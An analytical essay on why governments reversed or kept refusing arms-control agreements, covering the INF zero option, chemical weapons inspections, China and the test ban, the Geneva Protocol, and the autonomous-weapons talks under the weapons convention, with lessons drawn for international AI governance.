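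These four cases show what had changed by the time each government agreed. Because all four refusals were reversed, we can't tell from them how often governments kept refusing under the same conditions.

### The zero option

In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding that the United States would offer talks. If the talks failed, it would base 572 new missiles in Western Europe, of which 108 would be Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 would be slower cruise missiles (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*).

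On 18 November 1981, President Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20 and the older missiles.

Few people in Washington expected Moscow to agree. A month earlier, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told the National Security Council that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the idea, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter about the American negotiator Paul Nitze. Weinberger thought the Americans would be the "White Hats" whatever Moscow answered. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the proposal was "not negotiable". Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, did not see that as a drawback, according to History News Network. A diplomat quoted in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalled that people saw it as an attempt to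 sabotage the talks.

But some of its supporters were sincere. Bohlen and colleagues write that removing nearly all the Soviet missiles would have been the best outcome for NATO, and that the idea of eliminating a whole class of nuclear weapons appealed to Reagan himself.

The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nitze that he couldn't believe Reagan was serious. Moscow would have had to scrap missiles it had already paid for, in return for American missiles that had not yet arrived and might never do so, given the protests in Western Europe. "We are not naive people," the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said in November 1982, according to Time. Moscow also wanted the deal to count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side.

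Nitze tried a less absolute formula in the summer of 1982. On a walk in the woods outside Geneva, he suggested to his Soviet counterpart that each country keep 75 launchers in Europe. An American launcher held four single-warhead cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225. In return, the United States would have given up its Pershing II missiles. Nitze had no authority to offer this, and neither government accepted it.

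In November 1983, as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out.

### Five Soviet concessions

The two governments resumed talks in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Moscow then dropped its demands one at a time.

| Date | What Moscow gave up |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Compensation for British and French weapons |
| October 1986 | Its SS-20s in Europe, but not all those in Asia |
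| February 1987 | The link to strategic weapons and missile defence |
| April 1987 | The exclusion of the Oka, a new shorter-range missile |
| July 1987 | The remaining SS-20s in Asia |

The first date comes from Bohlen and colleagues. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* places that concession a year later, at the Reykjavik summit.

The concession of February 1987 is the best documented. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had offered to give up the missiles only as part of a package that also limited Reagan's planned missile defences. In early February, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, visited Moscow. Its members, who included Henry Kissinger, told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that there could be no progress while Moscow insisted on the package. On 25 February, Gorbachev's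 adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum that analysed the visit and urged him to separate the issues. The Politburo agreed the next day. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, followed Yakovlev's arguments very closely.

The memorandum is stronger evidence that an unofficial meeting influenced policy than Timerbaev's recollections of the 1960s, because it is about the visit and dates from the day before the decision. But the visitors weren't the only people making the case. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had called for a separate missile agreement at a forum in Moscow that winter. Yakovlev also had his own reasons, arguing that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who would leave office in two years, and that a bold offer would distract Europeans from the Soviet nuclear test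 planned for 26 February.

The Oka concession was harder for the Soviet military to accept. Soviet testers had flown the missile only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. But the American secretary of state, George Shultz, threatened to deploy similar missiles unless the treaty covered it. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed while Akhromeyev was out of the room, and nobody told him when he joined the meeting. Shultz's demand was more reasonable than it appeared from the tests, because a Soviet document from that October gives the Oka's real capability, with a modification, as up to 600 kilometres. Its drafters advised against telling the Americans.

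Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

### Inspectors on Soviet territory

The treaty also allowed the United States to inspect Soviet missile bases and station inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory. Moscow had resisted such inspections for decades.

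Moscow gave way first on a less sensitive subject. Since January 1984, a conference in Stockholm had been trying to agree on ways for European states, the United States and Canada to watch one another's military exercises. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, calls on-site inspection the most contentious issue there. At the end of August 1986, Moscow sent Akhromeyev himself to tell the delegates that it was ready to accept inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. The agreement gave foreign states their first automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside the Soviet Union, according to the newspaper's *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

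Foreign officers counting tanks on manoeuvres would learn much less than inspectors at a missile factory. The Stockholm agreement was therefore a fairly low-risk way for Moscow to find out what inspection was like, and for other governments to find out whether Moscow was serious about allowing it. The Soviet generals weren't alone in their reluctance. Lundin notes that military establishments in several countries strongly resisted on-site inspection.

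Historians disagree about how eagerly Moscow then accepted inspection of its missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton describe a Soviet proposal of March 1987 for inspections "anytime anywhere", which went well beyond what Washington would accept. Bohlen and colleagues say the Americans made nearly all the demands for verification, while Soviet negotiators offered few concrete ideas and often resisted. Both accounts could be right if Gorbachev agreed to inspections in principle while his negotiators in Geneva fought over the details.

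The Americans learned only in the final weeks that the first stage of the SS-20 was practically identical to that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The same factory made both. Without a way to tell them apart, there would have been no treaty. The solution included American inspectors at the factory gates in Votkinsk and, in return, Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah.

### Why Moscow accepted zero

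A change of leader doesn't fully explain Moscow's return to the talks. Moscow was quietly signalling its readiness to resume them by the end of 1984 and formally agreed to do so in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power.

However, all five concessions came under Gorbachev, and several needed a leader willing to overrule the armed forces. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the Oka decision a "state crime", and a more cautious leader might well have sided with him. Gorbachev was able to replace Sokolov that May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow.

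Economic strain explains only part of Moscow's decision to sign. Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could reform the economy, and he hoped the treaty would lead to much larger cuts in strategic weapons. Moscow didn't sign to save money on the missiles themselves, since the treaty eliminated only 3 to 4% of existing nuclear arsenals, according to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), and the Oka was expensive to destroy.

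The American missiles in Europe are the most disputed explanation. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that the talks would have ended as they did without the missiles. Gorbachev described the Pershing II as "a gun pressed to our temple". The Soviet side thought it could strike within five to eight minutes of launch, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, disputes the popular view that Reagan's military build-up produced the treaty, and notes that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied being overawed by American might. Dobrynin wrote that Reagan's belligerence had backfired.

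These claims are compatible because the Pershing IIs could make the zero option a better bargain for Moscow without frightening it into a general retreat. In 1981, the Soviet Union would have given up deployed missiles in exchange for the cancellation of planned American ones. By 1987, the same trade would remove deployed American missiles that it thought might destroy its leadership before anyone could react.

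New ideas about war also played a part, and a change in Gorbachev's view of missile defence fits the timing. By early 1987, Soviet scientists including Yevgeny Velikhov had helped convince him that Reagan's missile defences were unlikely to work, so he had less reason to hold up a missile treaty over them. Some other ideas were too old to explain the timing. Soviet military doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day in Europe, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that troops on a nuclear battlefield couldn't manage even 50, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Moscow deployed the SS-20 a few years later despite those findings.

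The deployments and the new leader were probably both necessary. From late 1983 to early 1985, American missiles were arriving in Europe while the old Soviet leadership was still in power, and Moscow made no important concessions. Without those missiles, Gorbachev would have had much less to gain from the same treaty, though nobody can test this.

The Soviet Union's interest hardly changed. According to Bohlen and colleagues, Moscow was never ultimately willing between 1981 and 1987 to accept a treaty that legitimised the American missiles, especially the Pershing II. It first rejected the zero option, then accepted it because no other way to get rid of them was left. Someone who asked in 1981 what Moscow most wanted, rather than whether it would accept Reagan's proposal, might have seen that a deal was possible.

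### Chemical weapons and a demand that Washington withdrew

In April 1984 the United States presented the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, with a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. The draft provided for regular inspections of declared sites and for challenge inspections. If one state suspected another of cheating, inspectors could go to the suspected site at short notice, and the accused state could not refuse.

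The draft referred to access to any location "controlled by the government of that state", according to the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*. Taken literally, that covered almost all of Soviet industry, which the state owned, but not a private chemical plant in New Jersey. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, according to FAS, an American scientists' organisation. Moscow complained that the inspections were too intrusive and accused Washington of trying to block the talks. Some American allies also thought the draft went too far.

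On 6 August 1987, Shevardnadze told the conference that the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. He invited delegates to visit Shikhany, a Soviet military chemical site. FAS reported that, contrary to expectations, Moscow had agreed to all the major provisions of the American verification plan.

By then, Moscow had accepted inspection at Stockholm and was negotiating inspection of missiles, so the chemical decision looks like part of a wider change of policy under Gorbachev. In July 1986, the United States had become the first member of the conference to publish information about its chemical stockpiles. That may have made the offer easier to trust, but it doesn't explain why Moscow waited another year.

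A more cynical explanation is that Soviet officials guessed the Americans didn't want such inspections either, and accepted in order to embarrass them. The invitation to Shikhany counts somewhat against this, because a government that only wanted to embarrass the Americans had no need to show foreigners around a military site. But Moscow could have had both motives, since wanting to embarrass Washington is compatible with being willing to accept inspectors.

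Once Moscow had accepted, American officials had to consider foreign inspectors arriving unannounced at secret military sites and at companies with trade secrets. Years after George Bush had presented the draft as vice-president, his administration still had not settled how challenge inspections should work. It eventually dropped the demand for inspections "any time, anywhere", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. That paper, which opposed the treaty, lists this among the concessions that sped up the talks. The convention that governments signed in January 1993 still has challenge inspections that a state can't refuse, but it lets the host limit what inspectors see.

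The Americans had discovered what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, the point at which inspection reveals more than a state can safely show. They discovered it late because a demand carries no risk as long as the other side is certain to refuse it.

Suppose Arvia, confident that Belmar will refuse, proposes that inspectors may enter any AI data centre in either country within 24 hours. Belmar concludes that Arvia would accept this, but can test that conclusion only by agreeing to the proposal. In fact, Arvia's ministries have never discussed which of their own data centres they would open, and Arvia may be unwilling to accept inspections with less than a week's notice or any access to military sites.

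Moscow had made a similar proposal in January 1986, when Gorbachev called for abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of the century. According to a biographer of Gorbachev whom Savranskaya and Blanton cite, the plan came from Akhromeyev's staff, who thought the chance of American acceptance was close to zero but expected the proposal to win propaganda points. Gorbachev took it more seriously, and later complained that if Westerners thought it was propaganda, they should test him by accepting it.

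But a government is sometimes willing to carry out a proposal it expects the other side to refuse. When Moscow accepted the zero option, Reagan overruled the officials who now opposed it and defended the treaty against its critics. Washington followed through on one of its two "impossible" demands and retreated from the other, so the proposals were a poor guide to what it would accept.

The amount of preparation behind a proposal is a somewhat better guide. The American missile draft of February 1982 promised strict verification but specified no measures. Washington produced a detailed inspection protocol only in September 1987, when a treaty was close. A government that demands inspections of its rival's AI laboratories but has no plan for receiving inspectors at its own has probably not decided whether it wants inspections.

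### China and the nuclear test ban

China condemned both the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and earlier efforts to restrict nuclear tests. It called the NPT discriminatory because the treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and requires every other member to do without them. It made a similar complaint about test bans, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of tests. A ban would have left them with much more data than a country that had just begun testing.

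China joined the NPT in March 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and domestic influences on China's arms control and nonproliferation policies* that China had "lambasted" both treaties and the chemical weapons convention for years before signing them in the 1990s.

Joining the NPT required less of China than Beijing's rhetoric had implied. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it joined as one of the five recognised nuclear powers and gave up no weapons, though it had to accept limits on the nuclear help it gave other countries. France, the other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, had already announced that it would join, which would have left China the last holdout among the five. Beijing also wanted to repair its reputation after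 the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

China would give up more by signing the test ban, because it was still developing new warheads. When negotiations began in Geneva in 1994, it joined them but kept testing. It also asked for an exemption for "peaceful nuclear explosions", which a country might use to dig a canal or release natural gas. Other governments objected that a peaceful explosion could teach a country just as much about weapons as a military one.

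In June 1996, China gave up the exemption in return for a clause allowing a later conference to reconsider it. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July, declared a moratorium the next day, and signed the treaty eight weeks later.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked in the mid-1990s whether China's new attitude to arms control came from learning or from adaptation. Learning would mean that Chinese officials had changed their basic beliefs about security and now thought, for example, that limits on every country could make China safer. Adaptation would mean that they had kept their old goals and changed tactics, because refusing now had greater drawbacks or joining had fewer. The distinction matters because a government that has only adapted may change back when its incentives do. Johnston thought most of the evidence fitted adaptation.

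The order of events in 1996 supports him, because a government that had come to see testing as bad for its own security would have had less reason to finish a series of tests before signing. American and Chinese officials had discussed arms control since the early 1980s, according to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001). If those talks changed Chinese beliefs, the change took well over a decade to show in China's testing policy.

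But adaptation doesn't fully explain why China signed. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the treaty still fixed China in an inferior position. In later work, Johnston gave more weight to China's concern for its image, because it had received little material reward for signing and would have been the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to refuse. A government that signs to avoid standing alone has not necessarily changed its mind about security, but it is considering more than its relative military strength.

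China's later behaviour doesn't settle the matter. It has announced no tests since 1996, which could mean that it now believes in the ban, or that it expects a new round of testing to benefit the United States more than China. China hasn't ratified the treaty, but neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty can't enter into force unless both ratify it, so China can say that it is waiting for the United States.

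The candidate condition with the strongest support here is a completed programme. It wasn't among the six predictions, but it fits the formula behind them. A country that has just finished its tests has less to gain from secretly testing again, so the temptation to cheat, T, is lower. Rivals' conduct also helped, since the other four recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time China signed.

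Developers of advanced AI have no obvious equivalent of a final test. A government might agree to pause after finishing a particular model, but it would expect the next one to be better.

### The United States and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The United States proposed and signed it, but President Coolidge's administration could not get it through the Senate in 1926. According to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, opposed it and called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". The Protocol then stayed in the Senate for two decades before returning to the executive branch in the late 1940s.

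By the 1960s the argument had shifted to the Vietnam War, where American troops were using tear gas and American aircraft were spraying herbicides to strip the leaves from forests. In 1966 Hungary charged at the UN that the Protocol prohibited both. The United States replied that the Protocol didn't apply to herbicides or non-toxic gases, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

President Nixon's administration reviewed US policy on chemical and biological weapons in 1969. The resulting report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), attributes the review's urgency to incidents in the testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage of chemical weapons, the dispute over Vietnam, and new arms-control proposals from abroad. In a summary, National Security Council staff found that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

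That November, Nixon renounced biological warfare and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, but not the use of tear gas and herbicides. He also decided to send the Protocol back to the Senate. When he submitted it in August 1970, he told the senators that it had 85 parties, including all the other major powers (Nixon, 1970).

President Nixon and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee now both wanted the United States to ratify the Protocol, but they disagreed about what it meant. Nixon asked the Senate to accept that it allowed the first use of tear gas and herbicides, and the committee refused. Foreign governments' interpretations did not settle the dispute. Japan thought the Protocol covered neither agent. According to FAS, Britain thought it covered older tear gases but not the newer CS, which Britain considered harmless to people.

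Officials disagreed about what to concede. *Memo for President Geneva Protocol* (1971) urged Nixon to end herbicide operations in Vietnam immediately, because that would put him in a good position to win the Senate's consent. But Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff later drafted advice to preserve the option of using both agents first. The deadlock continued until after Nixon resigned.

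Kissinger told President Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the Senate was unlikely to approve the Protocol unless the administration changed its stance. Ford maintained that the Protocol didn't cover tear gas or herbicides, but he settled the dispute by renouncing their first use in war as a matter of national policy. He made a few exceptions, such as using tear gas to rescue downed aircrew and herbicides to clear vegetation around American bases.

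Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, presented the settlement to the committee, and the Senate consented on 16 December 1974. Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975. On 8 April he signed the executive order setting out the new policy, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States completed its ratification two days later by depositing it with France, so the senators had their limits in writing before the Protocol bound the country.

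The change of president helped, but probably not much, since Kissinger advised both men. The withdrawal from Vietnam better explains the timing. American combat troops had left in 1973, so by late 1974 Ford could give up most wartime uses of these agents without interfering with military operations. Even then, he needed a formula that let each side keep its view of the law, so that the administration would not appear to admit that the United States had broken an international rule in Vietnam.

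This case supports the prediction about a domestic majority. Ford won the votes he needed with a promise about American policy, which no foreign government had to approve. The text of the Protocol did not change between 1925 and 1975. A sponsor of an AI pledge may hear that a government can't get it approved at home. Before reopening a text that other states have already accepted, the sponsor could ask whether a separate statement by that government would satisfy its legislature.

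### The four cases compared

None of the three governments that reversed themselves had been holding out mainly for better ways to catch others cheating, even though the theory predicts that a fearful state will sign once it can detect cheating. Moscow objected to being inspected, and in the test ban talks China worked to make on-site inspections harder to launch. The Geneva Protocol has no inspections. Better verification mattered more to the United States when it was proposing the missile and chemical treaties, and to the senators who would have to approve them.

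The table gives a rough judgement of how much each condition helped the refusing government to move.

| Condition | Missiles: Soviet Union | Chemical inspections: Soviet Union | Test ban: China | Geneva Protocol: United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership change | Strong | Strong | Little sign | Weak; the same adviser served both presidents |
| Verification | A concession by Moscow, not its condition | A concession by Moscow, not its condition | China wanted inspections to be harder to launch | None in the text |
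| Completed programme | No; Moscow gave up new missiles | Little sign | Strong; it finished its tests first | Partial; the troops had left Vietnam |
| Narrower scope | Mixed; no missile defence, but more types of missile | Not for Moscow; Washington narrowed the demand later | No; China gave up its exemption | Strong, but through national policy and not the text |
| Rival's conduct | Strong; American missiles were in Europe | Weak; Washington had published stockpile data | Moderate; the other four had stopped testing | Little sign; the other major powers had joined earlier |

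## Refusals that lasted, withdrawals, and studies of many states

Studying only refusals that ended in a signature leads to selection bias, the error that comes from choosing cases by their outcome. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power less than three years before the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its SS-20s, so a new leader seems to explain the change. A researcher who looks only at such cases will miss the many governments that kept refusing a treaty after changing leaders.

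Suppose that governments have refused 40 treaties, that ten of those refusals ended in a signature, and that a new leader took office before eight of the ten signatures. To judge whether a new leader makes signing more likely, we also need to know how often a new leader took office during the 30 refusals that lasted.

| | If 6 of the 30 lasting refusals also had a new leader | If 24 of the 30 did |
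|---|---|---|
| Signed after a new leader took office | 8 of 14 (57%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Signed without a new leader | 2 of 26 (8%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

If six of the lasting refusals also had a new leader, then a new leader makes signing about seven times as likely, but if 24 did, it makes no difference. The ten successes are the same in both cases.

Researchers can still use reversals to identify conditions that aren't necessary, since some governments sign without them, and lasting refusals to identify conditions that aren't enough, since some governments refuse even when they are met.

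### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission that the US would give them up under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the central idea as an international organisation that would control fissionable raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

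The United States would get rid of its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls afterwards. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect.

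The plan met two of the conditions that bargaining theory recommends. Its checks would have been stronger than those in any later arms-control treaty, and it would have bound the Soviet Union's main rival too. Hatz reports two explanations from other scholars for its failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring.

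The dates fit the first explanation well. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. The prediction about expected leads implies that a government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept second place. But Stalin might also have refused any plan that let foreigners run Soviet mines and laboratories. Washington never agreed to give up its bombs first, as Gromyko proposed, so nobody found out whether Moscow would then have let inspectors in.

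### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. In spring 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages.

On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would do little to help verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also said that more redrafting wouldn't fix it. The other delegations chose not to go on without the United States, and there is still no protocol.

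In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the US government complained that the inspections would both catch too little and reveal too much. The second complaint had some basis. American drug companies worried about their trade secrets, and that September the *New York Times* reported that the government had been running secret germ-weapon defense projects, some of which resembled work on making such weapons.

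George W. Bush had become president six months before the rejection, but agencies under President Clinton had already argued about the protocol for years. The change of president probably explains the bluntness of the refusal better than the decision to refuse. The United States had also accepted international inspections of private chemical plants when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Biological inspectors would have had to look in more places and would still have missed more, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ, while making a militarily useful stock of nerve gas takes a lot of equipment.

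In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The United States evidently still wants to catch violators. If Mahley's reasons were sincere, it would need a verification method that works better and discloses less information.

### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel landmines. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, stayed out at first because its army relied on landmines. It joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. In 2015, a list of successful reversals could have included Finland.

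In the summer of 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty and had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after its full-scale invasion of 2022.

These five countries joined without Russia when an invasion seemed unlikely, so a rival's membership wasn't necessary for them to sign, even though a state in a prisoner's dilemma should refuse to hold back alone. In the formula's terms, holding back became much worse for them once an invasion seemed likely, although the treaty's text and membership had hardly changed. A condition that persuades a government to sign has to last as long as the government is supposed to keep its promise.

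Most of the treaty's other members have stayed, but most of them don't border Russia, so few have had Finland's reason to leave. Their staying is rather weak evidence that they feel more bound by the treaty than Finland did.

### Autonomous weapons and the veto

The longest-running refusal about AI itself concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

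In November 2023, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this did not authorise anyone to negotiate or adopt a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

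The experts finished in early September 2026 with a text that all 128 parties could accept. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report left out some of the progress, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiations.

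Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large margins. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the 2024 vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly's official record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the next year's vote as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

The requests in these resolutions were modest. The 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and called on the parties to the weapons convention to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign was disappointed that the sponsors had deferred to the Geneva process, where the opponents could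 block everything.

The United Nations record shows that Russia voted against the first of these resolutions in 2023, and separately against four of its paragraphs. Russia said it opposed the resolution because it would undermine work under the weapons convention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In autumn 2025, Russia again told the Assembly's disarmament committee that it was dedicated to the convention and welcomed the experts' work, according to a United Nations transcript.

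The convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was a chance to test that dedication. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak and that the delegates never formally adopted an agenda, so they had to do everything in informal meetings.

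Rauf, giving personal views in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen (2026)), also described the bargaining over words. After talks that ran through the final night, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The text does not use "negotiate", and at Russia's insistence it omits "prohibitions and restrictions". The result could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)).

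#### Who resisted, and why

Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules. It does not name China, whose published definition of an autonomous weapon is so narrow that a ban might affect very little. The campaign's director, quoted in Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026), said about a dozen states were opposed in all.

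Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia. According to the Associated Press, Russia and the United States both want a freer hand to develop such weapons. The American delegation had told the UN in 2025 that it feared a global regime controlling AI.

The incentive to refuse has probably grown during the talks. Deen cites a *New York Times* report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine. Most of those drones still have a human operator, and activists say that armed drones have picked their own targets only in select instances. But an army that has seen what drones can do will expect more from autonomous ones, so T, the payoff from building the weapon while others hold back, is higher than it was in 2014. China signed the nuclear test ban after finishing its tests, whereas the main developers of autonomous weapons are still far from finishing their development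 work.

The number of countries in favour depends heavily on the question.

| What states supported | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| The UN resolution of October 2026 | 163 | Stop Killer Robots |
| A legally binding instrument in principle | 130 | Stop Killer Robots, in Edwards |
| Binding rules soon, at the Review Conference | About 100 | Reuters |
| The experts' text as a basis for negotiations | More than 70 | Automated Decision Research |
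| The formal proposal to start negotiating | 7 | Associated Press |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the UN has many more members than the convention and most supporters of a proposal don't sponsor it. Still, 163 votes for a mild resolution don't show that 163 governments are ready to sign a treaty.

#### What consensus does to the evidence

Suppose each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept it is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each had a 98% chance, the figure would be about 8%. Real governments don't decide independently, since allies move together and few want to be the only one blocking. But the calculation shows why drafters who need every party to agree keep removing provisions until very little is left.

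Deciding by consensus also hides what most governments think. As long as Russia is certain to object, another government that dislikes the draft can keep quiet and let Russia take the blame. A researcher then learns something about Russia's limits but almost nothing about those of other governments. If Russia dropped its objection, several other governments might raise their own.

The conference provides a little evidence about Washington's objections, because the United States could have blocked the new mandate and didn't. That is somewhat surprising if its main objection is to the UN as a forum. We can put the likelihood of not blocking at 0.3 under that explanation, and at 0.5 if Washington objects mainly to the content of AI texts or to multilateral texts that add to its duties. The probabilities then move from 0.10 to about 0.11 for content, from 0.20 to about 0.13 for the forum, and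 from 0.70 to about 0.76 for added duties. The shift should be small, because a government that keeps its veto gives up very little by letting others talk.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one among themselves, outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in the "Oslo Process", which produced a treaty in 2008. Rauf thinks supporters are increasingly prepared to do the same if the next two years go badly. They could then write much stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of both earlier treaties. Supporters would have to hope that rules the main producers reject would still make the weapons harder to sell or embarrassing to use.

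### Studies of many states

Four lasting or broken commitments are a useful check on four reversals, but eight cases are very few and not a random sample. Political scientists have tried to do better by studying every state that could have joined a treaty, including those that never did.

Even then, a lasting refusal may just be one that hasn't ended yet. By 1985 China had refused the NPT for 17 years, and a researcher would have called it a permanent holdout, but it joined in 1992. Event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, deals with this by estimating a hazard, which here is the chance that a state that hasn't yet joined will do so in a given year. At a hazard of 5% a year, about 40% of such states would join within ten years, and at 10% about 65% would. A state still outside when the data end counts as evidence of a low hazard, and the researcher doesn't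 have to assume it will never join.

Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar applied this approach to the NPT in a 2004 working paper, *Leaders and Laggards*. They asked which features of a country went with joining early or late, and found that, broadly, countries with more security reasons to want a bomb tended to hold out longer. The list of members fits this finding. Most countries had no prospect of a bomb and joined readily. Argentina and Brazil, which both had worrying nuclear programmes, waited until the 1990s. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

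#### Screening or constraint

This pattern makes it hard to tell whether the treaty works. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states have little interest in a bomb, and each has a 1% chance of trying to build one. The other 20 are interested, and each has a 30% chance. Now suppose that 76 of the uninterested states and four of the interested ones join a treaty that has no effect on any of them. About 2% of members will try to build a bomb, compared with 24% of non-members. The treaty will look effective, but the difference comes entirely from which states joined.

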